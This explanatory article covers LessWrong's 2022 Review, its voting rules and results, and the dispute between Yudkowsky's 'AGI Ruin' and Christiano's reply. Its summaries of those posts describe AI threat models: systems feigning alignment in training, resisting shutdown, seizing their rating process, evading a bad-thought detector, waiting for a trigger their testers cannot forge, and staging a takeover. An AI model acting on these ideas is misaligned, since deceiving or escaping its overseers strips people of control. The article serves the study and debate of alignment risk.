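# "AGI Ruin" and rival posts in LessWrong's 2022 Review

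## How the 2022 Review worked and where the posts finished

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of advanced AI. Every winter its users vote on which posts at least a year old have proved most valuable. The fifth vote, the 2022 Review, covered posts from 2022 and ran from December 2023 into early 2024. Four of the posts on the ballot belong to a single dispute about how likely humanity is to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how hard alignment will be. AGI is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

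Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two of the four posts. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and by his own count in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* had spent twenty-one years on the problem. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote another. MIRI had long concentrated on technical research, but Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority had become public communication and policy change, because its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, wrote the fourth post. He and Yudkowsky had argued at length on the forum in 2021.

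Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on 2 April 2022 UTC, when it was still the evening of 1 April in California. *AGI Ruin* followed on 5 June, Soares's post on the sharp left turn on 15 June, and Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on 19 June. The sharp left turn is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new domains but its alignment does not. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before voting in the Review began, so voters could judge the posts with considerable hindsight.

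### Three phases

*The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the event's opening announcement, set out the rules. From 4 to 17 December 2023, users cast preliminary votes on posts from 2022, and a post needed two of these votes to advance. Four weeks of reviews followed. A review on LessWrong is a special comment that assesses a post in hindsight. Only posts with at least one review reached the final vote, and the voting page displayed the reviews next to each post so that voters would at least skim them.

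Posts needed at least one review to reach the final ballot, and 195 of the 363 that survived the preliminary vote had none. One reviewer was enough, and that person could be the author, since the organisers encouraged self-reviews. *Death With Dignity* and the sharp left turn post each have exactly one review. Without that review, neither would have had a final place. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky that readers had liked about as much as the sharp left turn post, has no review and never reached the ballot.

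Members of the site's team disagreed in the comments about whether negative votes should help a post reach the review phase. One thought they should, arguing that a voter who goes out of their way to mark a post down has usually noticed something worth arguing about, and that unanimous negative votes on an influential post such as *Simulators* (an essay by the user janus on how to think about language models) would be a reason to review it. Another worried about overloading the reviewers and saw little point in examining posts that hardly anyone admired.

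The organisers gave conflicting rules about who could vote. The announcement required an account registered before January 2022, while *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)*, which opened the final ballot, required one from before 2021. The first date is almost certainly right. A year later, *The 2023 LessWrong Review* required an account from before 1 January 2023, which suggests the usual rule is that voters must have joined before the year under review began. The "2021" looks like text left over from the previous winter.

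The closing date moved too. Voting was planned for 14 to 28 January 2024, but it opened on 15 January with a new deadline at the end of the month. On 31 January a user complained that the ballot had closed that afternoon, European time, with about 200 points unspent. An organiser then extended the vote by 24 hours, which puts the actual close at about 1 February.

### What a vote cost and what it meant

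Each voter had 500 points. A vote of 1 cost 1 point, a vote of 4 cost 10 and a vote of 9 cost 45. Behind these prices is a rule that the first unit of strength costs one point, the second costs two, the third three, and so on, so that a vote of strength *n* costs

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

This is a form of quadratic voting. In theory, voters strengthen a vote until the next unit takes more points than it seems worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much about a post gives it roughly twice the vote. If a voter used more than 500 points, all their votes shrank in proportion.

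The budget was enough for eleven 9s, with five points left over. Someone who gave a 9 to each of the four posts in the AGI dispute used 180 points and had 320 left for other posts. Another voter could give a 1 to every post on the ballot and raise seven of them to a 9, using 476 points. Voters didn't have to choose between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because anyone who thought the attack and the reply were both indispensable could give each a 9. This had the same effect on the ranking as two partisans each giving a 9 to one side.

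The announcement defined a 9 as "a crucial piece of intellectual progress", and the voting post defined it as "extremely important". A 1 meant that the post was good, and a 4 that it was quite important. None of these scores measured agreement. The organisers suggested that reviewers ask whether a post made accurate claims and how they knew, but also what it added to the conversation and how it had changed their thinking or actions. A reader who thought Yudkowsky was wrong on most points, but had spent a year working out why, could reasonably give his post a 9.

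### Turnout

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives the numbers for that year and, for comparison, for the first Review and the one just before.

| | 2018 Review | 2021 Review | 2022 Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published that year | 1,703 | 4,506 | 5,330 |
| Posts nominated | 75 | 452 | 579 |
| Reviews written | 120 | 209 | 227 |
| Voters | 59 | 238 | 333 |
| Votes cast | 1,272 | 2,870 | 5,007 |

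Of the 579 posts nominated in the 2022 Review, 363 entered the review phase and 168 reached the final vote. Reviewing grew much more slowly than voting, even though the organisers offered cash prizes and awarded 31 of the 227 reviews between $50 and $200 each.

The table makes the growth since 2018 look more dramatic than it was, because only users with more than 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. (Karma is the running total of readers' votes on a post, or on everything a user has written.) Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible users took part. In the 2022 Review, 121 voters had at least that much karma, so the number of established users voting roughly doubled. Most of the remaining increase came from letting users with less karma vote.

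Those 121 voters were a little over a third of the electorate, but they cast 2,801 votes, or 56 per cent of the total. They averaged 23 votes each, against about 10 for everyone else. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, earlier Reviews gave the votes of users above 1,000 karma three times the weight of other users' votes. If the organisers applied that rule to the 2022 ranking, and if the two groups voted with similar strength, then the 121 had about four fifths of the total voting weight.

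The 168 posts received 5,007 votes, an average of about 30 each. The famous posts surely drew more, but further down the list a handful of voters could move a post several places, so the difference between 43rd and 48th, for example, means little.

### Final places

The places below start from 1, but the results page numbers its list from 0, so a post it marks 42 finished 43rd. "Preliminary" is a post's position after the first two weeks, in the top twenty that RobertM (2023) published in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*. The karma figures date from April 2025.

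| Post | Author | Preliminary | Final | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Yudkowsky | 1st | 1st | 929 |
| *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* | Yudkowsky | 2nd | 2nd | 354 |
| *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Christiano | 4th | 3rd | 898 |
| *Let's think about slowing down AI* | Katja Grace | 9th | 4th | 551 |
| *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* | Soares | 20th | 14th | 313 |
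| *Simulators* | janus | 3rd | 15th | 631 |
| *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* | Katja Grace | 12th | 18th | 371 |
| *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn* | Soares | below 20th | 43rd | 272 |

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote two of these, and they argue against Yudkowsky's pessimism in different ways. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from December 2022, criticizes the tendency among people worried about AI to dismiss any attempt to slow it as hopeless. Grace replies that societies have often held back profitable technologies, and that the supposed race to build AGI is not worth winning if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from October 2022, sets out the standard argument for catastrophe, which is that advanced AI systems will have goals, those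 goals will be bad by default, and the systems will be able to impose them. Grace responds that useful systems may not need to pursue goals very single-mindedly, values slightly different from ours may be tolerable, and intelligence may confer less power than the argument assumes. The post came 18th and is the most thorough critique of the whole case to finish near the top.

Yudkowsky's two posts led from start to finish. Below them, some rankings changed considerably over the month of reviewing. *Simulators* dropped twelve places, and *The shard theory of human values*, another much-discussed theory, fell from 15th to 49th. *Simulators* has eight reviews, more than any other leading post, while *AGI Ruin* has three. The reviews may have lowered its ranking, but the final ballot also drew its own set of voters, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

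Karma gives a rather different order. It has no budget and no waiting period: readers vote as they read, mostly in the first days. By that measure *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply were nearly level, far ahead of almost everything else from 2022, while *Death With Dignity* was tied for 24th. Karma is a net figure, so a post that plenty of people dislike can end up with a middling total however much its admirers love it, and that may be what happened here; with 546 comments it was certainly not a post that people ignored. Another of Yudkowsky's, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, was 34th by karma and finished 6th in the Review. The sharp left turn post hardly moved, at 45th by karma and 43rd in the vote. (The April 2025 figures include a year of extra readers, some of whom the Review itself will have sent.)

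Several other replies to Yudkowsky and Soares did badly. Zvi Mowshowitz's point-by-point commentary, *On A List of Lethalities*, came 113th. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which DeepMind researchers said where they agreed and disagreed with the list, came 116th, although it had been 15th by karma. A post by some of the same researchers that tried to make the idea of a sharp left turn more precise came 157th of the 161 posts with a positive final score. Andrew Critch's critique of the "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for one decisive use of an aligned AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, did somewhat better at 88th. Voters did reward disagreement with Yudkowsky, but almost only in posts by Christiano and Grace.

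Posts that finished in the top fifty received a place in a permanent gallery on the site, a specially designed page, and gold buttons above the title that lead to the reviews, as kave (2024) described in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. These replaced the printed books made for winners of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 Reviews, which the team gave up because each set took four or five months of staff time. The sharp left turn post qualified in 43rd place.

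### AI posts and everything else

The top seven posts were all about AI. The highest-ranked post on another subject was Ben Kuhn's *Staring into the abyss as a core life skill*, in 8th place. Judging by their titles, roughly thirty of the top fifty concern AI.

None of the top three posts in the previous winter's vote were about AI. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists *Strong Evidence is Common* first, an essay on why "PR" is corrosive and reputation is not second, and *Your Cheerful Price* third. The highest-placed AI post, a technical report from Christiano's research centre, was 4th. Yudkowsky's recorded debate with the researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment came 10th. His debate with Christiano over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, came only 49th. A year later, posts on much the same dispute, by some of the same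 people, took first and third place.

As soon as the preliminary results appeared, a commenter on RobertM's post argued that AI posts were winning because AI had become the main topic since 2022 and the readership had shifted with it, not because they were better than the best of the other posts. The commenter said a single ranking would imply that people who wrote about anything else were hobbyists on an AI site, and proposed ranking the two kinds of post separately, perhaps as two lists of twenty-five.

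The complaint also had a strategic side, which the voting rules support. A vote of 1 gives by far the most strength per point, five times as much as a vote of 9. A voter who came to LessWrong only for the non-AI posts could therefore do the most damage by giving each of those a 1 and each AI post a −1, which would use 168 points and open a gap of two between the groups. AI enthusiasts could do the reverse. Separate rankings would remove the motive. The commenter added that many of the AI posts were too technical for a general reader to judge, a problem separate rankings would not solve.

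One team member still saw value in taking stock of a common top fifty but agreed to consider splitting the review prizes. Another thought the site would probably separate AI posts from the rest when displaying the winners, and might go as far down the rankings as 75th place to find enough posts on other subjects. The results still came out as one list. The gallery then sorted the winners into six "books", including AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety.

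The sweep did not happen again in the 2023 Review, which had 408 voters and a new system that weighted votes more finely by karma. *AI Control*, on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the precautions, came first, but essays on gene editing and hidden social facts came third and fourth. Soares came second with a post about noticing when everyone else is dropping the ball, and Yudkowsky came sixth with his call to shut down AI development altogether. Christiano's *My views on "doom"* finished 43rd.

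## Yudkowsky's two posts: "AGI Ruin" and "Death With Dignity"

*AGI Ruin*, the post that won the 2022 Review, opens with Yudkowsky explaining that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, and was now publishing a badly organised list of rants because the alternative was to publish nothing. The list has 43 numbered points. In Section A (points 1 to 9), he argues that humanity has to solve alignment at full difficulty. In Section B (10 to 36), he argues that the machine learning of 2022 offers no way to do it, and in Section C (37 to 43), that the people working on the problem are not going to find one. Many of the points respond to proposals he was tired of hearing, so the numbering does not follow a single chain of reasoning, although about half the points do form one.

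In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky assumes orthogonality, the idea that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that nobody is on course to do it in time.

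### Why the AI has to be dangerous

The first two points are about how powerful AGI could become. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why AGI should stop at the human level. As an example of what a much smarter system could do, he imagines it emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, persuading someone to mix the results into the first stage of a microscopic factory, and later killing everyone on Earth in the same second.

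He thinks most of the danger comes from point 3. Researchers can experiment on systems too weak to kill anyone, but eventually somebody will run one that is strong enough, and if it is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Point 4 adds a deadline, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leading groups all hold back, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

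Yudkowsky argues that building a weak, safe AI is not enough. A sponge is also safe, he says, but it does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. The first aligned AGI therefore has to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from destroying the world. His stock example is burning all the GPUs in the world, which he says he doesn't recommend but uses as a slight overestimate of the power required. In point 7, he argues that if a weak, harmless AI could do the job, people could probably do it already.

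Much of the argument depends on this step. If governments and companies could end the danger gradually, through ordinary politics and many moderately capable systems, no single AI would need the ability to burn all the GPUs, and people would face the difficulties in Section B later, perhaps better prepared. One commenter asked why nobody should attempt a pivotal act without AGI, by winning over the governments and armies that already have the power to shut things down. Yudkowsky's list gives little reason to rule that out, other than his pessimism about people's willingness to try.

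### Why training would not carry over

If the argument so far is right, the AI has to be dangerous. Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better, but they can't do this with outputs that kill the person doing the scoring. They have to train the system in safe conditions and hope that whatever alignment it learned there still holds in dangerous ones. Training on the real task would avoid this problem, but according to point 11, they can't do that either, because they can't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs.

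Deception makes the leap worse. An AI might behave well during training to fool its makers, and nobody knows how early this would appear compared with the other problems of very capable systems. In point 13, Yudkowsky supposes that it appears in the middle, so about half of the problems first appear later, in systems that may already be hiding their faults. Researchers could try to provoke those problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them and find solutions that still worked on the real systems. Yudkowsky makes clear that he assumes "half" because the order is unknown, so the figure only illustrates the difficulty.

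His main evidence that goals fail to carry over is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to pass on their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship and who invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that this break came late. By his reckoning, people were still more or less doing what selection had "trained" them to do when farming began, 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans. Contraception arrived in the burst of technology at the end. An AI could likewise seem aligned until late in its growth.

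Point 21 gives a reason to expect this again. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and training improves the beliefs by penalising those predictions. Training doesn't correct an AI whose goal matches its makers' wishes in training but differs elsewhere, because that AI scores just as well in training as an aligned one. Yudkowsky concludes that abilities generalise further than alignment does. Soares developed this idea ten days later as the sharp left turn.

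This asymmetry does not depend on evolution, which helps Yudkowsky's argument because evolution is a single case. He calls it our one example of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and predicts that readers will find excuses to ignore it. A commenter raised a better objection, that many people still have children despite contraception, so some of what evolution selected for has survived. The analogy makes it plausible that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones, but another argument is needed to show how far they will differ and whether that is far enough to kill everyone.

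"AGI Ruin" also argues that developers can't simply install the right goal. Training acts on behaviour, and an AI that wants to help people will behave much like one that wants high ratings while people control the ratings. Once the AI that wants high ratings is strong enough, its best move is to take over the rating system and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Yudkowsky generalises the point with a webcam, arguing that for any picture or rule about pictures, the webcam could show the right thing while people outside its view are in danger.

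That leaves two broad approaches, and Yudkowsky rejects both in point 24. Developers could build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, but he thinks this is far too complicated for a first try. Or they could build one that doesn't share our values but lets people correct it and shut it down, a property called corrigibility. MIRI had tried to find a coherent formula for such an agent and failed. An AI fetching coffee has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off, and the same goes for almost any other task. Training a capable AI to accept shutdown, he says, is like teaching a system that already understands arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. It may give that answer on the training examples, but the answer conflicts with everything else it knows.

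Inspecting the AI wouldn't make the plan work either. Researchers in 2022 could not read a large model's intentions from its internal numbers. Yudkowsky argues in point 27 that if they trained a model not to set off a detector for bad thoughts, they would partly be training it to have fewer bad thoughts and partly training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. People cannot check the AI's plans instead, because an AI is only useful for a pivotal act if it can think of plans that people couldn't.

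A commenter on *AGI Ruin* disputed that last claim, arguing that checking a mathematical proof is often far easier than finding one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that an AI trying to get a trap past its checkers would probably succeed, and that catching the trap would still leave them without a safe plan. In his view, checking adds a little confidence when the AI is already aligned and does almost nothing when it isn't. The disagreement depends on how well an AI can disguise a harmful plan from people with tools and time, and neither side had evidence about that.

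### Section C and the first objections

In the last seven points Yudkowsky turns from AI to the people studying it. He says most of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also argues that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise, and that no organisation has a plan whose flaws he can't see immediately. Finally, he still had to write the list himself, which he took to mean that nobody else could.

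Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments by citing earlier publications for many of the points. Yudkowsky invited him to name difficulties the list had missed, and Hubinger produced five off the top of his head. One was that testers can never rule out deception by searching for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, because a deceptive AI could wait for a signal that it can recognise but they cannot forge. Yudkowsky urged him to turn the five into a post, but said he had been looking for more central problems. The exchange weakens the boast in Section C, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he had asked for people who would write such lists without being prompted.

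Other commenters questioned the post's premises. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, pointed out that many of Yudkowsky's "true things" are guesses about a technology nobody had seen, and that other researchers' guesses often contradict them. Matthew Barnett doubted that raw intelligence explains human power. He argued that early humans were not especially powerful, and that their descendants became so by accumulating knowledge and cooperating. The first AGIs will enter a world where people already do both, so he expected their advantage over us to be much smaller than ours over chimpanzees. One reply argued that AIs might read each other's code, share memories and copy themselves, in which case a civilisation of AIs would cooperate far better than ours does. A third commenter added that such AIs could become powerful as a group while each was still fairly unimpressive, so it isn't obvious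 that their cooperation makes the problem harder.

Two longer responses reached the final ballot, and both ranked low. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is not an alignment researcher, published his commentary eight days after the list appeared and agreed with most of the list. One reviewer repeatedly compared the commentary with the original and decided that it captured the core points very well. The reviewer also thought it important that Yudkowsky not be the only person making those points.

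The DeepMind survey is more informative because it shows which points other specialists accepted. Eight members of the company's alignment team rated their agreement with each point and added comments, and Victoria Krakovna published the anonymized results. They largely agreed that AI can surpass human ability, that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training an AI on a goal does not make it pursue that goal, and that corrigibility does not come naturally to capable systems. They disagreed most with the argument for a pivotal act. They thought somebody has to end the period of danger, but it need not be a few people acting alone in one dramatic step. They were divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building dangerous AGI, and on whether capabilities generalise further than alignment.

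Eight people from one team are a small sample, and they had all chosen to work on alignment. A single rating also couldn't show that respondents often accepted a point as stated while doubting that it made catastrophe much more likely. Even so, these researchers shared much of Yudkowsky's technical diagnosis but rejected his claim that humanity must face all of the problems at once.

Krakovna's review of her own survey won one of the Review's cash prizes. She had not repeated the survey, but guessed that the team's opinions were about the same or somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. She reported that the team was now working on basically everything the original post had suggested. Progress on AI governance in 2023 had made her more hopeful about global cooperation, and she thought that the language models of the time had surprisingly little tendency to pursue long-range goals, given how capable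 they were. Unlike most reviewers of these posts, she revisited specific disagreements and considered which side the new evidence favored.

### The reviews of "AGI Ruin"

One review of *AGI Ruin* begins with "+9", the highest vote available, and praises "a powerful set of arguments" that AI will soon cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, probably wrote the review, since a copy of the post's header saved by the Longterm Wiki lists him as a reviewer.

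The second reviewer values the post as a reference because it collects in one place the reasons some people put the probability of doom so high, and recommends rereading all of it about every eighteen months. They rate Section C most highly, calling it quotable and saying that it predicted trends which had continued, but explain that their professional background equips them to judge that section better than A or B. This limits how much the review supports the post's case for extinction, which is mostly in A and B.

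The third review appears to be a single sentence from someone who, after reading the list, began avoiding other people's views on alignment to develop their own. Yudkowsky would presumably approve, because he had written that reading the list could not make anyone a core researcher and that what mattered was being able to write it unprompted.

All three reviewers found the post useful, which the Review had asked about. None of them checked any of its technical points against what had happened in the year and a half since publication. Voters who wanted sustained criticism had to turn to other posts, especially Christiano's.

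### "Death With Dignity"

Two months before "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which gives advice on how to live with the later post's conclusion. It is written as a series of questions and answers and starts from the premise that humanity will not solve alignment or even put up much of a fight. Since he considers survival out of reach, Yudkowsky says people should help humanity die with more dignity. He still ties dignity to survival, defining an action as dignified to the extent that it raises humanity's log odds of surviving.

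The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Doubling humanity's odds of survival earns one bit of dignity, whatever the starting chance. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent improves the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which is roughly a doubling. Raising it from 50 to about 67 per cent doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The two improvements count about the same, although the first saves humanity in only one more world out of a hundred and the second in about seventeen more.

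Measuring survival in log odds seems strange, but it changes fewer decisions than one might expect, because from any given starting point, whatever raises the chance of survival most also raises the log odds most. It does change how progress feels. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1 per cent chance will almost certainly see every project end in failure, and may give up or start pretending that the chance is better. Counting progress in bits gives that person a goal they can achieve.

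Yudkowsky was particularly worried about people pretending. People facing a hopeless problem are tempted to assume some piece of good luck, reasoning that nothing matters without it, and then to assume another. A plan that needs five independent strokes of luck, each with a one in five chance, has about a one in three thousand chance of working, and the person who made it has stopped preparing for the world they actually live in.

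He also warned against desperate acts, because readers who believed him might conclude that anything is permitted when everyone is about to die. He wrote that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, that no such option exists in real life, and that the next proposal to sacrifice ethics won't work either.

When *AGI Ruin* came out, a commenter asked how his warning fitted with burning all the GPUs, which by their estimate would kill tens of millions of people. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that an intervention on that scale would give the world a long reprieve, and that he was safe to be around because he knew he would never have such an option. The commenter objected that if humanity's prospects are better than Yudkowsky believes, he is wrong in most of the worlds where people survive, and those are the worlds where his restraint matters.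 The objection is a good one, because his warning rests on a forecast about which options will turn up and so offers little protection against somebody who is sure they have found the exception.

### Was it a joke?

Yudkowsky published the post for April Fools' Day, and its last question is whether it is a joke. He answers that of course it is, then adds that the post is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really became that desperate. When pressed on which world readers should believe they live in, he tells them to work out what is true. Some readers were unsure how to take the post. One commenter took a long time to decide whether it gave Yudkowsky's real opinions or the ones he expected to hold in some possible future, and for that reason hesitated to call it candid.

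"AGI Ruin," published in June, mostly settled whether Yudkowsky meant the April post seriously. It is just as pessimistic and uses the language of dying with dignity several times, but it isn't presented as a joke. The least serious part of the April post was probably its title, which parodied an official announcement.

Enough people thought MIRI had given up that by February 2023 the forum had a post called *I don't think MIRI "gave up"*. Yudkowsky's definition of dignity counts against their view, because giving up does nothing for the odds of survival. MIRI's later turn to public communication and policy also counts against it, although that turn came from much the same pessimism that readers had taken for surrender.

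### Despair and recruitment

Some readers found the post demoralising despite how it defined its terms. The user AI_WAIFU rejected it with an obscenity and said that helping humanity die with dignity emotionally amounts to giving up. They doubted they would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the reasoning intact and might motivate people more.

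One commenter compared the optimists to a man who spends his life building a time machine because the prize would be so great, and can't bear to notice that it isn't working. The commenter thought he would do better to try something less ambitious, like inventing a flying car. Another reader found the post a relief, like feeling the ground under their feet. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought that both sides were right about different people, since some lose touch with reality when they insist on hope and others lose their motivation without it. The colleague said each reader should experiment to find out which kind they are.

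In the comments, a reader who disliked the post asked why so many people had voted for it. Several replied that they thought it was true. Another commenter disagreed with Yudkowsky, putting the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but had voted for the post because they wanted people to state their beliefs openly. Another had seen a private draft listing the reasons for doom, very probably an early version of the June list, and thought the public post was worth perhaps 5 per cent as much.

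One person answered that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, so they had decided to try to solve alignment themselves. Someone else warned in reply that the post would have the opposite effect on others and would do some of them psychological harm. The same person worried about Yudkowsky's effect on outsiders, and mentioned a brother who dismissed the risks of AGI largely because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult.

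Twenty months later, a reviewer sided with the recruit. LessWrong's combined list of reviews omits titles, but this review fits *Death With Dignity* and hardly any other post on the ballot. The reviewer would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the post. Newcomers had told the reviewer that they hadn't realised how dire things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem under control.

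That claim is a guess based on occasional conversations. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and *AGI Ruin* all appeared within the same twelve months and must have brought in many people independently. The reviewer was also talking to people who had joined the field, and would not have met anyone who read "Death With Dignity" in April 2022 and decided there was no point in joining.

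## Christiano's reply and its reviews

Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* two weeks after *AGI Ruin*. He copied the form of Yudkowsky's post, including what he called its rambling style, and listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, giving little argument for most of the disagreements. He said in the comments that he put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. He estimated the risk of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20 per cent, rather than 99.99, and the risk of extinction at a bit less.

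### What Christiano accepts

Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves people little chance to resist. He thinks this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive technology. He also thinks that catastrophically dangerous systems could exist soon, that experts may not agree about the danger until such systems exist, and that even agreement might not help. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to this kind of challenge, and COVID made him less confident. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, perhaps months.

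He also accepts much of the technical argument in "AGI Ruin". He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that almost any goal gives a capable enough AI a reason to score well in training, because scoring well preserves its influence over the world. He also agrees that an AI will learn an accurate picture of its surroundings more reliably than it learns to be nice. Christiano endorses the advice in "Death With Dignity" to improve humanity's log odds of survival instead of betting on one lucky break.

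### Learning from failure

Christiano's first disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failure would be fatal, but he rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach them anything about alignment. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, work on open theoretical questions, and pursue unmet goals for understanding neural networks. He worries that nothing forces developers to do this work, because they can sell valuable products and go on to build AGI without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

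Christiano applies the same reasoning to deception. Yudkowsky worries that early deception would hide later problems, and Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they don't solve it, everyone dies anyway, and if they do, they can go on to study the other problems. This assumes that researchers would know when they had solved it. Hubinger's example of an AI that waits for a signal its testers can't forge gives some reason to doubt that they would.

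Christiano also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He expects that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those traits would have lasted across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

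Christiano argues that people could check an AI's plans, citing experience in research and development, where he says checking a solution is nearly always much easier than finding one. Commenters offered counterexamples, such as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Another commenter argued that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, so checking an expert's work takes much the same expertise as doing it.

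### Gradual takeoff and the pivotal act

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's stories of doom describe what would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI. He argues that somewhat weaker systems would come before any AI that could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, and that they would already have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. He also argues that AIs would find it hard to hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, because developers keep training them to do impressive things and this training selects against any that hold back.

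He expects AI to improve itself gradually too, through the same kind of research that people do. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Developers will keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent, so he sees no reason alignment methods would have to survive one drastic leap from weak AI to strong.

If Christiano is right about this, nobody needs a pivotal act. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger by doing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. None of these steps has to be decisive. Christiano also thinks a pivotal act is politically unwise. A company powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would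 correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that achieving such restrictions through ordinary politics would be a historically unusual success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival.

One commenter doubted that aligned AIs would be allowed to use the free energy. People might refuse to let an AI secure their nuclear weapons or release defensive nanobots that would spread across national borders, whereas an unaligned AI would not wait for permission. This is a serious problem for Christiano's gradual route, which requires people to trust their AIs with a great deal of power and requires that trust to be justified.

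### The charge of overconfidence

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano repeatedly calls Yudkowsky overconfident. He says that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems established research fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is therefore weak evidence that nobody can. He also criticises Yudkowsky for rejecting whole lines of research after finding fault with one version. A research programme succeeds if future researchers can find some version that works, so a critic has to consider the best existing proposals and how people might improve them.

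Christiano also doesn't think Yudkowsky's record justifies much deference. Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and he expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano argues that if twenty years of evidence support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share them. Christiano offers to make competing predictions and expects to do slightly better.

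He also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written the list. His centre's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, describes at least ten difficulties that he considers as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's.

Much of Christiano's list also rests on judgment, including his views about how research usually goes. But he often claims only that nobody yet knows the answer, which takes less evidence to support than a claim of near-certain doom.

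### What most researchers thought

The shorter of the two reviews calls Christiano's post a "great complement" to Yudkowsky's list because, where the two disagree, most people working on the problem were and still are closer to Christiano. The reviewer still sometimes referred people to the post when social media had given them the impression that the debate was between a united "safety" camp and the "optimists". The reviewer gives no figures for the majority view, but the DeepMind team's answers on pivotal acts are also closer to Christiano's position.

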